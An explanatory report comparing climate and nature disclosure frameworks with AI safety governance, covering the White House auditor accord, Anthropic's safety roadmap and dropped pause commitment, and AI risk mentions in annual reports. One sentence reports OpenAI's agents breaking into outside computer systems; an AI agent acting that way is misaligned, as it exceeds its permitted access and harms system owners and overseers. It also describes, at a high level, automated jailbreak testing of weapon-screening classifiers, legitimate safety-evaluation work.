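The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review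 compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

The questions asked about Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements also apply to this one. A board committee is responsible for oversight. It receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, but there is no timetable beyond the first meeting. Its job is to see that the company fixes problems, and Mascellino's list of its duties includes neither a power to stop a release nor any mention of pay. The committee's independence will also depend on the company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who sit on it.

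Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor or board committee finds. The TCFD asks companies to describe their oversight publicly but does not require them to have any. The accord has roughly the opposite gap, since a company could set up every layer of oversight on time without outsiders being able to tell whether it works.

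The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. That could be a real incentive while the administration is paying attention, but only if someone notices the failure. It is much easier to notice that an audit contract is unsigned than that a committee meets without asking difficult questions.

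### Cheap to name, but possibly answerable

There is a fairly strong case that naming a board committee is weak evidence of real oversight, because a company can quickly create one, staff it with existing directors, and describe it in a paragraph. The North American climate figures fit this view, since far more companies there described their board oversight than reported on their resilience.

Defenders can reply that when a committee is named, journalists, courts and employees know whom to ask after something goes wrong, and members who expect those questions have a reason to read the reports carefully. American law gives this argument some support. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell pursue its directors over a listeria outbreak that had killed three people, partly because the board had no committee for food safety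 and no regular process for discussing it. Directors of a company whose main risk is safety therefore have a legal reason to set up a committee. They also have a reason to set up a weak one, because a committee with a schedule and minutes helps their defence.

OpenAI's experience supports both sides, because disclosure told people whom to ask but did not get them an answer. The dismissed researchers knew where to send their letter, as governance disclosure intends, but they addressed it to three bodies, each of which could treat it as another's responsibility. Kolter's position is also public, yet by 10 September he had not commented publicly on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems.

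A record of decisions would be the most useful addition. A committee with the final say on releases could publish how many models it considered each year, how many it delayed or refused, and what conditions it placed on the rest. Even one documented refusal, with a date and a reason, would be better evidence of oversight than any description of the committee's powers.

The absence of refusals would be weaker evidence, at least at first. Managers who expect a committee to reject a dangerous model may never propose releasing it. A short run of approvals could also be due to chance. If a committee has a 10 percent chance of stepping in on each release, independent of the others, it has a 28 percent chance of not stepping in on any of twelve releases. Over forty releases that chance falls below 2 percent, so a long run of approvals would begin to suggest that the committee approves releases without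 real scrutiny, unless managers were filtering out the bad proposals first.

Smaller interventions are therefore also worth recording, such as the committee asking for another round of tests, restricting who could use a model, or making the company fix a fault before release. The order of events matters at least as much. Members could have changed the outcome if they received the risk assessment and an outside review two weeks before the release, but not if the assessment arrived the day after, however qualified they were.

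Companies have good reasons to withhold such records. If a company announces that its committee refused a model because it could help someone design a weapon, rivals and criminals learn that the model exists. A developer could avoid most of this risk by publishing totals once a year and details after a delay, or by letting the outside auditor confirm the figures. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire could do this from their first year, but only if their contracts give them access to the committee's minutes and the right to publish what they find.

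## Climate transition plans and published AI safety plans

Thousands of companies say they have a transition plan for adapting to a low-carbon economy, but few publish enough detail for an outsider to check it. In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a similar plan for AI safety, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By October the company had reported meeting four of the eight original goals and had retired the only one on alignment, the work of making AI models behave as intended. When Anthropic introduced the roadmap, it also dropped a commitment to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, which some critics consider a broken promise.

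### From targets to plans

A cement maker can promise net zero emissions by 2050 without changing anything this year, and most of the executives who make the promise will have retired before then. The TCFD's 2017 recommendations covered targets and progress towards them. They did not call for companies to disclose a transition plan, as the environmental law charity ClientEarth pointed out in its response to the draft of the TCFD's 2021 guidance. The final guidance (TCFD, 2021) covered transition plans as well as metrics and targets.

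A company following the guidance describes its current emissions, the dates and coverage of its targets, and the actions and business changes that will achieve them. According to Accounting for Sustainability, a British organisation that works with finance directors, the company should also consider describing its assumptions and uncertainties, and should review the plan periodically.

The British government launched the Transition Plan Taskforce (TPT) in 2022 to work this out in more detail. According to a draft of the TPT's *Implementation Guidance*, early plans varied in quality and often lacked detail on short-term actions. The TPT's 2023 framework has five elements: foundations (the company's aims and assumptions), implementation strategy, engagement strategy (how it will work with suppliers, customers and governments), metrics and targets, and governance. The TPT (2024) recommended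 defining "short term" as three years or less, to match how often it expected companies to republish their plans. Readers of each new plan could then check whether the company had met the short-term targets in the last one.

The IFRS Foundation took over the taskforce's materials in 2024. In June 2025 it published guidance based on them for reporting on transition plans under IFRS S2. The standard does not require a company to have a plan, but a company that has one must disclose its main assumptions and what the plan depends on, say how it is paying for its climate actions, and report progress on plans it disclosed earlier.

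*International practices in climate transition plan reporting* (2025), a study published for the UK's actuarial profession, compares definitions of a transition plan. Under IFRS S2, a plan lays out a company's "targets, actions or resources". The EU's standard uses "and" instead of "or" and ties the plan to limiting warming to 1.5°C. Under a literal reading of IFRS S2, a list of targets with no actions or resources behind it would count as a plan.

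A 2024 EU directive required large companies to adopt a climate transition plan and carry it out. As S&P Global reported, the European Commission then proposed removing the duty to carry out the plan, and in December 2025 EU legislators agreed to drop the duty to adopt one as well.

### A checklist

The criteria in these documents are largely the same and reduce to four questions. The table shows bad and good answers a cement maker might give to each.

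| Question | Hard to check | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| What will change, and by when? | Net zero by 2050 | Carbon per tonne of cement 15% below 2015 by 2027 and 25% below by 2030 |
| What will the company do, and with what money? | Invest in low-carbon technology | Replace one kiln in 2027, for $150 million already in the budget |
| What does the plan depend on? | A supportive policy environment | A carbon dioxide pipeline the government has promised for 2032; without it, the oldest plant closes |
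| How will readers learn about progress? | Regular updates | A figure for each target every year, checked by the auditor, with superseded targets left online |

An interim target matters because it falls due while the people who set it are still in their jobs. The budget is a useful check on the target, since a company that plans to cut emissions by a quarter but has set aside nothing for new kilns probably does not expect to succeed.

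Disclosing a dependency is honest, but it also gives the company a ready excuse if its plan fails. The good answer in the table avoids this by including what the company will do if the pipeline never arrives. IFRS S2 requires companies to disclose dependencies but not fallback plans.

### How many plans are credible

CDP counts how many of the companies that answer its questionnaire disclose a set of indicators it considers necessary for a credible plan. Reuters' *Fewer than one in 200 companies have credible climate plans, says CDP* reported that 81 of 18,600 companies disclosed all 21 indicators. The number rose to 140 the following year, according to CDP (2024), while 5,906 companies reported having a plan in line with 1.5°C. At most about one in 42 of the companies reporting such a plan had therefore disclosed all the indicators.

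More recent figures are better, though CDP also reports them more generously. CDP's *Climate Transition Plans* reports that in 2025, 47 percent of companies disclosed on at least eight of that year's 23 indicators, and 15 percent disclosed on 16 or more. Eight is about a third of the list, and a company could reach it without covering financial planning. Like the TCFD's counts, these figures do not measure quality.

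In the actuarial study, researchers assessed the plans of 72 of the world's largest banks, insurers and asset managers and 78 large industrial companies in sectors such as mining, utilities, and oil and gas. They judged each plan against the TPT's framework and a similar one from the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a coalition of financial firms. Companies based in Britain or the EU were much more likely to have a credible plan. Financial firms with a better CDP score were also much more likely to have one, but industrial firms with a better score were not. The researchers also found signs that financial firms were "greenhushing", or doing more about climate change than they publicly admit. None of the large UK pension funds published a plan that followed the TPT's recommendations.

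The regional result fits the earlier finding that European companies disclose more about resilience, and again it is hard to separate the effect of law from that of investors. One of the two yardsticks was British, so British companies may have scored well partly because they wrote their plans with it in mind.

There is less evidence on whether companies keep to their plans, and most of it concerns targets. CDP (2025) assessed the companies with the greatest environmental impact among the nearly 25,000 that report to it, and found that 10 percent showed tangible action on climate and nature. It also reported that only one in three businesses was on track to meet its own emissions targets. Russell (2025), in *TPI Ltd. Chair's reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025*, drew similar conclusions from the company assessments that the Transition Pathway Initiative produces for investors.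 More companies had set long-term net zero targets, but short- and medium-term targets were still lacking. Most companies disclosed no transition plan, and the emission cuts companies reported did not match their ambitions.

Nobody seems to have shown that companies with detailed transition plans cut emissions more than similar companies without them. But a plan at least makes failure visible, which is roughly what Anthropic says its roadmap is for.

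### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic introduced the roadmap in February 2026 as part of a rewritten safety framework. The roadmap's goals cover four areas: security (stopping people from stealing or tampering with its models), safeguards (preventing misuse), alignment and policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes them as public goals on which the company would openly grade itself, "not hard commitments". Anthropic hoped that publishing them would push departments with other priorities to cooperate.

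The table follows the eight original goals up to 19 October 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the page.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards: internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Security: start one to three "moonshot" research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; Anthropic replaced it with goals for two projects |
| Policy: publish proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Met, Anthropic said on 8 July |
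| Alignment: uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Safeguards: find weaknesses better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Safeguards: investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Several areas: record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Security: strengthen internal systems across the board | 1 July 2027 | Open |

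This is a good record for eight months, and in some ways the roadmap is better than a typical climate plan. Anthropic logs every change with a date and keeps the old wording on a separate page, *Previous goals* (2026). For many goals, it stated in advance how confident it was of success. It has not extended the deadline for any of the three open goals since February, and in October it added data centre and platform security to the last of them.

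Some of the goals were easy to meet, however. The data retention goal called for an internal report, followed by either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. Anthropic finished the report and announced in May that it would not set a new goal, because it was already running a large project on the subject. Outsiders have not seen the report. Similarly, a policy goal added in October, on controlling the pace of AI development, commits Anthropic to publish either a proposal or its reasons for not publishing one by 15 January 2027.

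It is hard to tell a change of priorities from a missed deadline, as Anthropic's moonshot projects show. One project was to work out how Anthropic would operate under extreme security, with isolated networks. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on its broader security goal. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, although it had put little work into the physical security controls in the original description. Anthropic has promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Its explanation for the delay is plausible, but readers have no budget or staffing figures to test it against.

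The retired alignment goal is the most important change. Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public account of how its models should behave. The company had promised to keep it up to date, to check a sample of its training data against it, and to test its own arguments that its models were aligned. It reported testing those arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It stopped running the data check routinely because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That could mean the data were clean or the check was weak.

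Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its deadline and said it needed time to consider which alignment goals work best. "Partly missed" would have been a fairer grade than "retired". The roadmap has since had no dated alignment goal except a rule to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

The timetable also has a gap. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, but the broad security goal is not due until July 2027.

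No other frontier developer appears to publish a comparable list of dated safety goals and grade itself on them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with safety frameworks, but these mostly describe what a developer will do once a model reaches a capability threshold, whenever that happens. OpenAI's best-known dated goals concern capability. In October 2025, it said it aimed to have an AI system working as a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The deadlines that six companies accepted under the White House accord are the closest equivalent, but they mostly cover setting up oversight.

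### One goal against the checklist

Anthropic's goal of finding weaknesses better than outside testers is a good test case because it is finished. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around these safeguards. In February it set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the paid participants combined.

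**What will change, and by when?** The goal had a date and a point of comparison, which is more than many climate targets have. It had no interim dates, so readers could not have known before October whether the work was on schedule. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'.

Anthropic published no budget or headcount. Williams and Freund suggested that it commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which would easily fill this gap.

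Anthropic said it had a technical approach in mind but was only moderately confident, because success depended on solving a research problem. Success did not depend on governments or competitors, so the company could not have blamed them for failure.

Anthropic reported progress by publishing a comparison of its automated system with the people who took part in its bounty programme between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

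The numbers are impressive, but they do not quite match the goal. The comparison covered only the biological classifiers, although the goal also included chemical weapons. The published figures also compare the system with the best single submission each time, whereas the goal referred to the participants' collective ability. If fifty people each find a different weakness, a system could beat the best of them and still miss most of what they found together. The 24 results come from only eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be.

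Anthropic says it judged the findings as a whole and plans to publish more detail. No outsider has confirmed the result yet. But readers can find these gaps only because Anthropic published the original wording and the figures, and few of the climate plans CDP has counted would do as well under the same check.

### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy that it described in the October 2024 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under the new policy, the company keeps its existing protections and publishes the roadmap, but it no longer promises to stop if its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic also used to set itself the standard of having security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models, but now makes this a recommendation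 for the whole industry.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the fullest case against the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old thresholds were useful to outsiders because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit that it had broken its word. The new policy requires Anthropic to make a strong argument for safety in some circumstances, but Anthropic decides which arguments are strong. Mowshowitz also worries that a company with no duty to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to do so.

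Anthropic's main defence is that the risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its influence. It also argues that the old commitment distorted its judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive measures or a pause, so staff had a strong incentive to conclude that it had not. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at length on similar grounds.

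Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but came to see it more positively. They point out that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They doubt that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that it would not keep. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the commitment was firm, and they fear that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the roadmap.

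The argument about incentives is convincing up to a point, since a company that punishes itself for admitting danger will be slow to admit it. But an outside body could have decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would have addressed the bias and kept the commitment. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk assessments more broadly, and reply that Anthropic could do more to help create them.

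The dispute continued in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the dropped commitment among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility and pointed to costly steps it had taken for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. On the same day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to proceed safely.

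The pause is good evidence for the defenders, since Anthropic held back its products when no rule forced it to. The critics wanted to know in advance what would make the company stop, and the pause does not fully address their concern, because no goal in the roadmap required it.

### Plans that depend on other people

Many net zero plans have the same problem as Anthropic's old policy. A cement maker cannot reach net zero if the government never builds the pipeline and lets in untaxed cement from abroad. In July 2024 Air New Zealand dropped its 2030 emissions target, explaining that it did not control the supply of new aircraft, the price of cleaner fuel or the support it got from regulators. All of this was true, and a careful reader could have foreseen most of it when the airline set the target.

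Transition plan guidance deals with this by having companies separate what they control from what they don't, and Anthropic now does something similar. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

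This commitment is conditional and states a consequence, which counts in its favour under the checklist. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the condition holds. Anyone can see whether a pipeline exists, whereas Anthropic itself judges how far behind its competitors are, using information it may not be able to share. Mowshowitz noticed that the February version also contained no promise for the case he thought most likely, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safety measures.

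Companies can also influence the things they say they depend on. CDP includes policy engagement among its indicators because a cement maker that blames weak carbon prices has a poor excuse if it also lobbies against higher ones. Williams and Freund apply the same reasoning to Anthropic, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, the company should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since published a policy framework and set two more policy goals. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI development.

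A fixed date offers weaker protection in an AI safety plan than in a climate transition plan, particularly when nobody knows how fast the models will improve. A cement maker that replaces a kiln a year late emits an extra year's worth of carbon, which is a limited harm, but if a safeguard arrives a year after the capability it was meant to contain, the harm could already have happened. Anthropic could tie each goal to both a date and a capability, so that its broad security work would be due by 1 July 2027 or before it uses a model that can automate AI research, whichever comes first. That would restore part of the old commitment, but Anthropic would have to be willing to delay using the model if it was ready before the security work was finished.

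## The same four pillars applied to nature: the TNFD

Nature reporting is the best available test of whether the four pillars could work for AI, because it has already adapted them from climate to another subject. In 2023 the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) published recommendations that keep all eleven TCFD items and add three. By September 2026 more than 1,000 organisations had published at least some of the recommended information. The items on procedure needed little more than new wording. Measurement and scenarios were much harder to adapt, because nature has no common unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide and the same action can be harmless in one place and very damaging in another.

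### Fourteen items instead of eleven

The TNFD started work in October 2021 with 40 senior executives from companies, financial institutions and firms that serve them. It released four trial versions of its framework over the next two years, and more than 200 organisations tested them.

The TNFD's *Recommendations of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* (2023) add two terms to the TCFD's "risks and opportunities". A *dependency* is something a company needs from nature, and an *impact* is something it does to nature. A cement maker might depend on a river for cooling water, while its quarry drains a nearby wetland. Either can become a financial risk. A drought could stop the plant, or the government could refuse to renew the quarry's permit.

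| TNFD item | Change from the TCFD |
|---|---|
| Governance A and B | The same questions about the board and management, now covering dependencies and impacts too |
| Governance C | New: human rights policies and engagement with Indigenous Peoples, local communities and others affected |
| Strategy A | Adds dependencies and impacts |
| Strategy B | Adds dependencies and impacts, the value chain and any transition plan |
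| Strategy C | Resilience under different scenarios, with no counterpart to the 2°C scenario |
| Strategy D | New: the locations of important sites |
| Risk and impact management A(i) | How the company identifies and assesses issues in its own operations, including dependencies and impacts |
| Risk and impact management A(ii) | New: the same for its value chain, meaning its suppliers and customers |
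| Risk and impact management B | Adds dependencies and impacts |
| Risk and impact management C | Almost unchanged |
| Metrics and targets A | Almost unchanged |
| Metrics and targets B | Measures of dependencies and impacts take the place of greenhouse gas emissions |
| Metrics and targets C | Adds dependencies and impacts |

Of the TNFD's recommendations, Governance C goes furthest beyond the TCFD. A company should describe which communities it consulted, the results, and how it obtained their consent. It should also confirm that those communities agree with the description, whereas under the TCFD's items the company alone decides what to write about its own conduct. Governance C also asks for a summary of the company's lobbying on nature.

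Under Strategy D, the company publishes a list or map of its *priority locations*, the places where it operates in an ecologically sensitive area or has found a material dependency, impact, risk or opportunity. The list or map should cover the company's own sites, but its suppliers' and customers' sites only "where possible". That exception could be large for a food company or a retailer, since most of its effects on nature occur on other people's land.

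### Why nature strained the format

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, so a company can add up the emissions from all its sites and compare the total with a competitor's. Companies have had a common method for this, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, since 2001. The TNFD (2023) acknowledged that nature has no universally agreed equivalent and called this a significant challenge.

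Adding up effects on nature can be misleading. Suppose a cement maker has one plant in a wet region and one in a dry region, and each draws 500,000 cubic metres of water a year. The company cuts its use by 100,000 at the wet site and raises it by 50,000 at the dry one. Its total falls by 5 percent, but the damage has probably grown. If the figures were tonnes of carbon dioxide, the fall would be an improvement.

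The TNFD chose a list of core metrics instead of a single unit. The metrics include the area of land a company uses, the pollution it releases and the water it takes from places where water is scarce. A company that leaves one out should briefly explain why. Most of these metrics measure pressure on nature, and the list has only a placeholder for the condition of ecosystems.

The other difficulty is that much of the harm a company does to nature never costs it anything. If dust from a quarry kills the insects that pollinate nearby orchards, the farmers bear the loss. The TCFD could treat emissions mainly as a sign of future taxes, but many governments and campaigners wanted nature reports to cover the harm itself. In December 2022 nearly 200 governments agreed on a global biodiversity plan, and one of its targets was for large companies to disclose their impacts on nature as well as the risks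 they face.

The TNFD accommodated both views. Every company should report what is material to investors, and a company that wants or needs to can also report impacts that matter to other people. This made the recommendations usable both in countries that follow the ISSB and in the European Union. However, the compromise made reports somewhat less comparable, because two cement makers with identical quarries can follow the same recommendations and publish quite different information.

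### The LEAP procedure

To help companies find out what to report, the TNFD wrote a procedure called LEAP, which stands for locate, evaluate, assess and prepare. A cement maker would use it roughly as follows.

- **Locate.** The company maps its sites and main suppliers and checks which are in or near sensitive ecosystems. It finds that one of its six quarries borders a protected wetland.
- **Evaluate.** It works out what each of these sites needs from nature and does to it. The quarry pumps out groundwater to keep the pit dry, which lowers the water level in the wetland.
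- **Assess.** It considers what this could mean for the business. The quarry's permit expires in 2031, and if the government refuses to renew it, the nearest kiln loses its limestone.
- **Prepare.** It decides how to respond, sets targets and chooses what to publish. It might return the pumped water to the wetland and report the water level every year.

This order makes sense because a company that began with its financial risks would probably overlook a wetland that has never appeared in its accounts. Starting with a map makes the company look at places where it has caused harm that has not yet cost it money.

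LEAP is optional guidance, so a company can adopt the recommendations without using it. Readers therefore need the company's description of its process (the risk and impact management items) to judge whether its list of priority locations is short because it has few such locations or because it searched superficially.

### Scenarios without a reference scenario

The TNFD's basic scenario exercise is a four-step workshop (TNFD, 2023). Participants identify the forces that affect the business, place the company or one of its sites on two axes of uncertainty, work through written storylines, and list the decisions that follow.

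*Nature Scenario Analysis in Practice* (Ciftci and Pollard, 2026) explains the two axes of the TNFD's scenarios. The first is how far ecosystems lose their ability to provide services such as clean water and pollination, which corresponds to physical risk. The second is how well markets, governments and other forces align to protect nature, which corresponds to transition risk. Crossing the axes produces four futures, and the TNFD wrote a one-page story for each. In "Go fast or go home", for example, ecosystems decline severely and governments and investors respond forcefully. In "Sand in the gears", the decline is just as severe but the response is disorganised.

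The exercise relies on narrative because most of the numbers it needed did not exist. A company studying climate can take a carbon price and a temperature from the IEA or the NGFS. But climate scenarios leave out other causes of damage to nature, such as pollution and the decline of pollinators, and in mid-2025 the NGFS was still working on nature scenarios for central banks. The NGFS also identified a trade-off between local scenarios, which can show the risk to a particular quarry, and global ones, which are needed to show how a shortage in one country spreads through trade.

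The TNFD's *Discussion paper on Conducting advanced scenario analysis* (2023) described both qualitative and quantitative approaches, and a company could apply either to a narrow or a broad question. Narrative scenarios are a reasonable choice for a first attempt, since a made-up index of ecosystem health would only look precise. But they give outsiders few figures to check. For example, a cement maker's narrative might not state how much water the company expects its river to lose.

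### How many organisations report

The number of organisations publicly committed to TNFD reporting grew from 320 in January 2024 to 620 by July 2025 and 733 by early November 2025. Japan had the most of any country at that point, according to *Future Prospects of the TNFD* (Goldner, 2026). Growth then slowed. *Over 830 firms and investors have now committed to disclosing nature risks* (Holder, 2026) reports a total of just over 830 by October 2026, including investors managing $26 trillion.

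Actual reporting grew faster. Sustainability Online's *TNFD reporting doubles to more than 1,000 organisations* (2026) counts more than 1,000 reporting organisations across 56 countries and regions. That exceeds the number of committed organisations, so some must be reporting without having made the public commitment. But the count includes any organisation with "some level" of aligned disclosure, according to BusinessGreen's *TNFD* (2026).

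Take-up in the United States is very low. Among companies that publish sustainability reports, 1 percent of those in the Russell 1000 and 2 percent of those in the S&P 500 applied the TNFD, according to G&A Institute figures cited in *TNFD Releases Inaugural Status Report* (Morrison, 2025).

### What the early reports contain

The TNFD (2025) found that companies reporting at least one of the fourteen items covered 8.7 on average. Depending on the dataset, between 75 and 87 percent of them covered at least five, and between 11 and 36 percent covered all fourteen. These figures leave out every company that reported nothing, whereas the TCFD's 58 percent included such companies, so the TNFD's figures are not directly comparable, although they look better. In one dataset of about 7,000 companies, only 542 showed some intentional use of the TNFD's items. The TNFD stressed that it had not reviewed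 the quality of the disclosures.

Ciftci and Pollard collected 478 TNFD reports published between March 2022 and June 2026 and found nature scenarios in 127 of them, or 27 percent. That is well above the 11 percent of companies that made the TCFD's resilience disclosure, but these organisations had volunteered to report on nature, and including a scenario is easier than making that disclosure.

The researchers then examined 29 reports that they considered comparatively strong, so the other 98 are probably weaker. Even among the 29, many companies had presented existing goals as the result of a scenario exercise. Most extended their climate scenarios instead of building ones specific to nature, and the results often had no clear connection to management decisions. Companies typically picked two of the TNFD's four scenarios, fewer than the TCFD had advised for climate.

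They also doubted the common excuse that data are missing. In their view, there may now be enough data for detailed analysis of particular places, and staff who can interpret them are scarcer.

Evidence from South Korea is similar. About one in ten companies in the benchmark KOSPI share index discloses how it depends on and affects nature, and most of those give little measurable information, according to Eco-Business' *Only one in 10 South Korean listed firms discloses nature-related risks*.

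### What the ISSB decided

In November 2025 the ISSB said it would draw on the TNFD's work to develop disclosure requirements on nature. Accounting Today's *ISSB to take over work of TNFD on nature-related financial disclosures* reported that the ISSB would use the TNFD's metrics and, where appropriate, LEAP. The TNFD agreed to finish its technical work by the third quarter of 2026 and then pause.

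The TCFD's climate recommendations became a full standard, IFRS S2, but in April 2026 the ISSB chose to propose a weaker instrument for nature, a Practice Statement. Companies could comply with the ISSB's standards without applying it. For those that chose to apply it, the statement would have the full effect of a standard, according to XBRL International's *ISSB agrees path forward on nature-related disclosures* (2026). A government could also make it compulsory.

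The ISSB's main reason was that changing the rules would disrupt countries and companies still adopting its first two standards. It also pointed out that IFRS S1 already requires companies to disclose material risks from nature, so the Practice Statement would mainly explain how to do so. This is a fair argument, but in a magazine survey that the TNFD cited, 77 percent of asset managers and asset owners wanted a dedicated nature standard.

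The ISSB published the draft in October 2026, and the IFRS Foundation is taking comments until 19 February 2027. The board will then decide whether to keep it as a Practice Statement. Before publication, *ISSB Targets October for Proposed Nature Disclosure Practice Statement* (Morrison, 2026) listed governance, strategy, and metrics and targets among the draft's topics, along with location and the link between nature and climate.

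The ISSB therefore seems to have kept Strategy D's focus on location. It is less likely to keep the TNFD's wider view of impacts, because it writes its standards for investors. Harm to a wetland would count if it threatened the quarry's permit, but not on its own.

### A second case: inequality

The Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures (TISFD) is applying the same structure to a company's effects on people. Its first draft, published in May 2026, covers employees, workers in the value chain, consumers and communities, and addresses subjects such as labour rights, well-being and inequality. The final version is due in late 2027.

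ESG Today's *TISFD Launches Proposed Framework for Reporting on Human Rights, Social Impact* describes five general requirements. Four of them (materiality, scope, time horizons and engagement with affected people) have close equivalents in the TNFD's recommendations. The fifth calls for information about harm a company imposes on others that could add up to a risk for the whole economy. An employer that pays very low wages may save money, but if most employers do the same, consumers have less to spend and every investor's portfolio could suffer.

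This gives investors a reason to care about harm even when the company that causes it never bears the cost, which neither the TCFD's focus on company finances nor the TNFD's two kinds of materiality quite provides. It will be hard to apply, since no single employer can calculate its share of an economy-wide risk. The taskforce has left methods for tracing such risks, scenario analysis and most of the work on metrics to later versions.

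### What carried over and what had to be new

Both taskforces could reuse the questions about boards, managers and risk processes almost immediately, because those questions do not depend on the type of risk. The familiar layout also saves companies work. In the TNFD's survey, 78 percent of respondents that had published nature disclosures combined them with their climate reporting.

Common measures took much longer. The Nature Positive Initiative launched a general set of measures for the condition of nature on 13 October 2026, three years after the TNFD's recommendations, according to *Landmark State of Nature Indicators and Metrics launched*.

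Publishing the TNFD format first plausibly created demand for those measures, although the 2022 biodiversity agreement did too. But until companies use common measures, they can complete every governance and process item and still leave readers with no good way to compare the damage at one quarry with the damage at another.

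## What annual reports now disclose about AI risk

About two in five listed companies in Britain and the United States mention AI as a risk in their annual reports, compared with fewer than one in twenty in 2020. Most name only a general area of concern. In a study of British reports from 2025, only 4.3 percent were mostly specific about matters such as how a harm could happen and what the company was doing about it. Companies often mention discrimination and cyberattacks but rarely mention several of the risks that AI experts consider most severe. Even most listed companies that build general-purpose models rarely mention these risks.

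### How many companies mention AI risk

American listed companies describe their most significant risks in a section of their annual report, the Form 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies whose risk section contained at least one of the terms rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024, with most of the growth after 2022.

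Some matches in the risk section do not describe a risk. When the researchers read 495 of the matching sentences, they discarded 51 that were headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI". The 43 percent figure may therefore be slightly too high, although a search for fixed terms also misses companies that describe AI in other words.

About a quarter of the companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the description of their business. They may fear the use of AI by competitors or criminals. The researchers suggest that companies are also cautious about promoting their own use of AI because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has acted against exaggerated claims.

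The British figures are similar. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Among the 339 reports available by April 2026, the share was 66 percent, but that may change as more companies report.

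Larger companies are much more likely to mention AI risk. In 2025, 69 percent of reports from FTSE 100 companies did so, compared with 6 percent on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. More than a third of AIM reports mentioned AI, so most of the AIM reports that mentioned AI did not identify it as a risk.

In 2025, 72 percent of S&P 500 companies reported AI as a material risk, up from 12 percent in 2023, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) by The Conference Board, a business research group. That count used filings available by mid-August. The group's later release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, used data to December and raised the figure to 83 percent.

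### Which risks they mention

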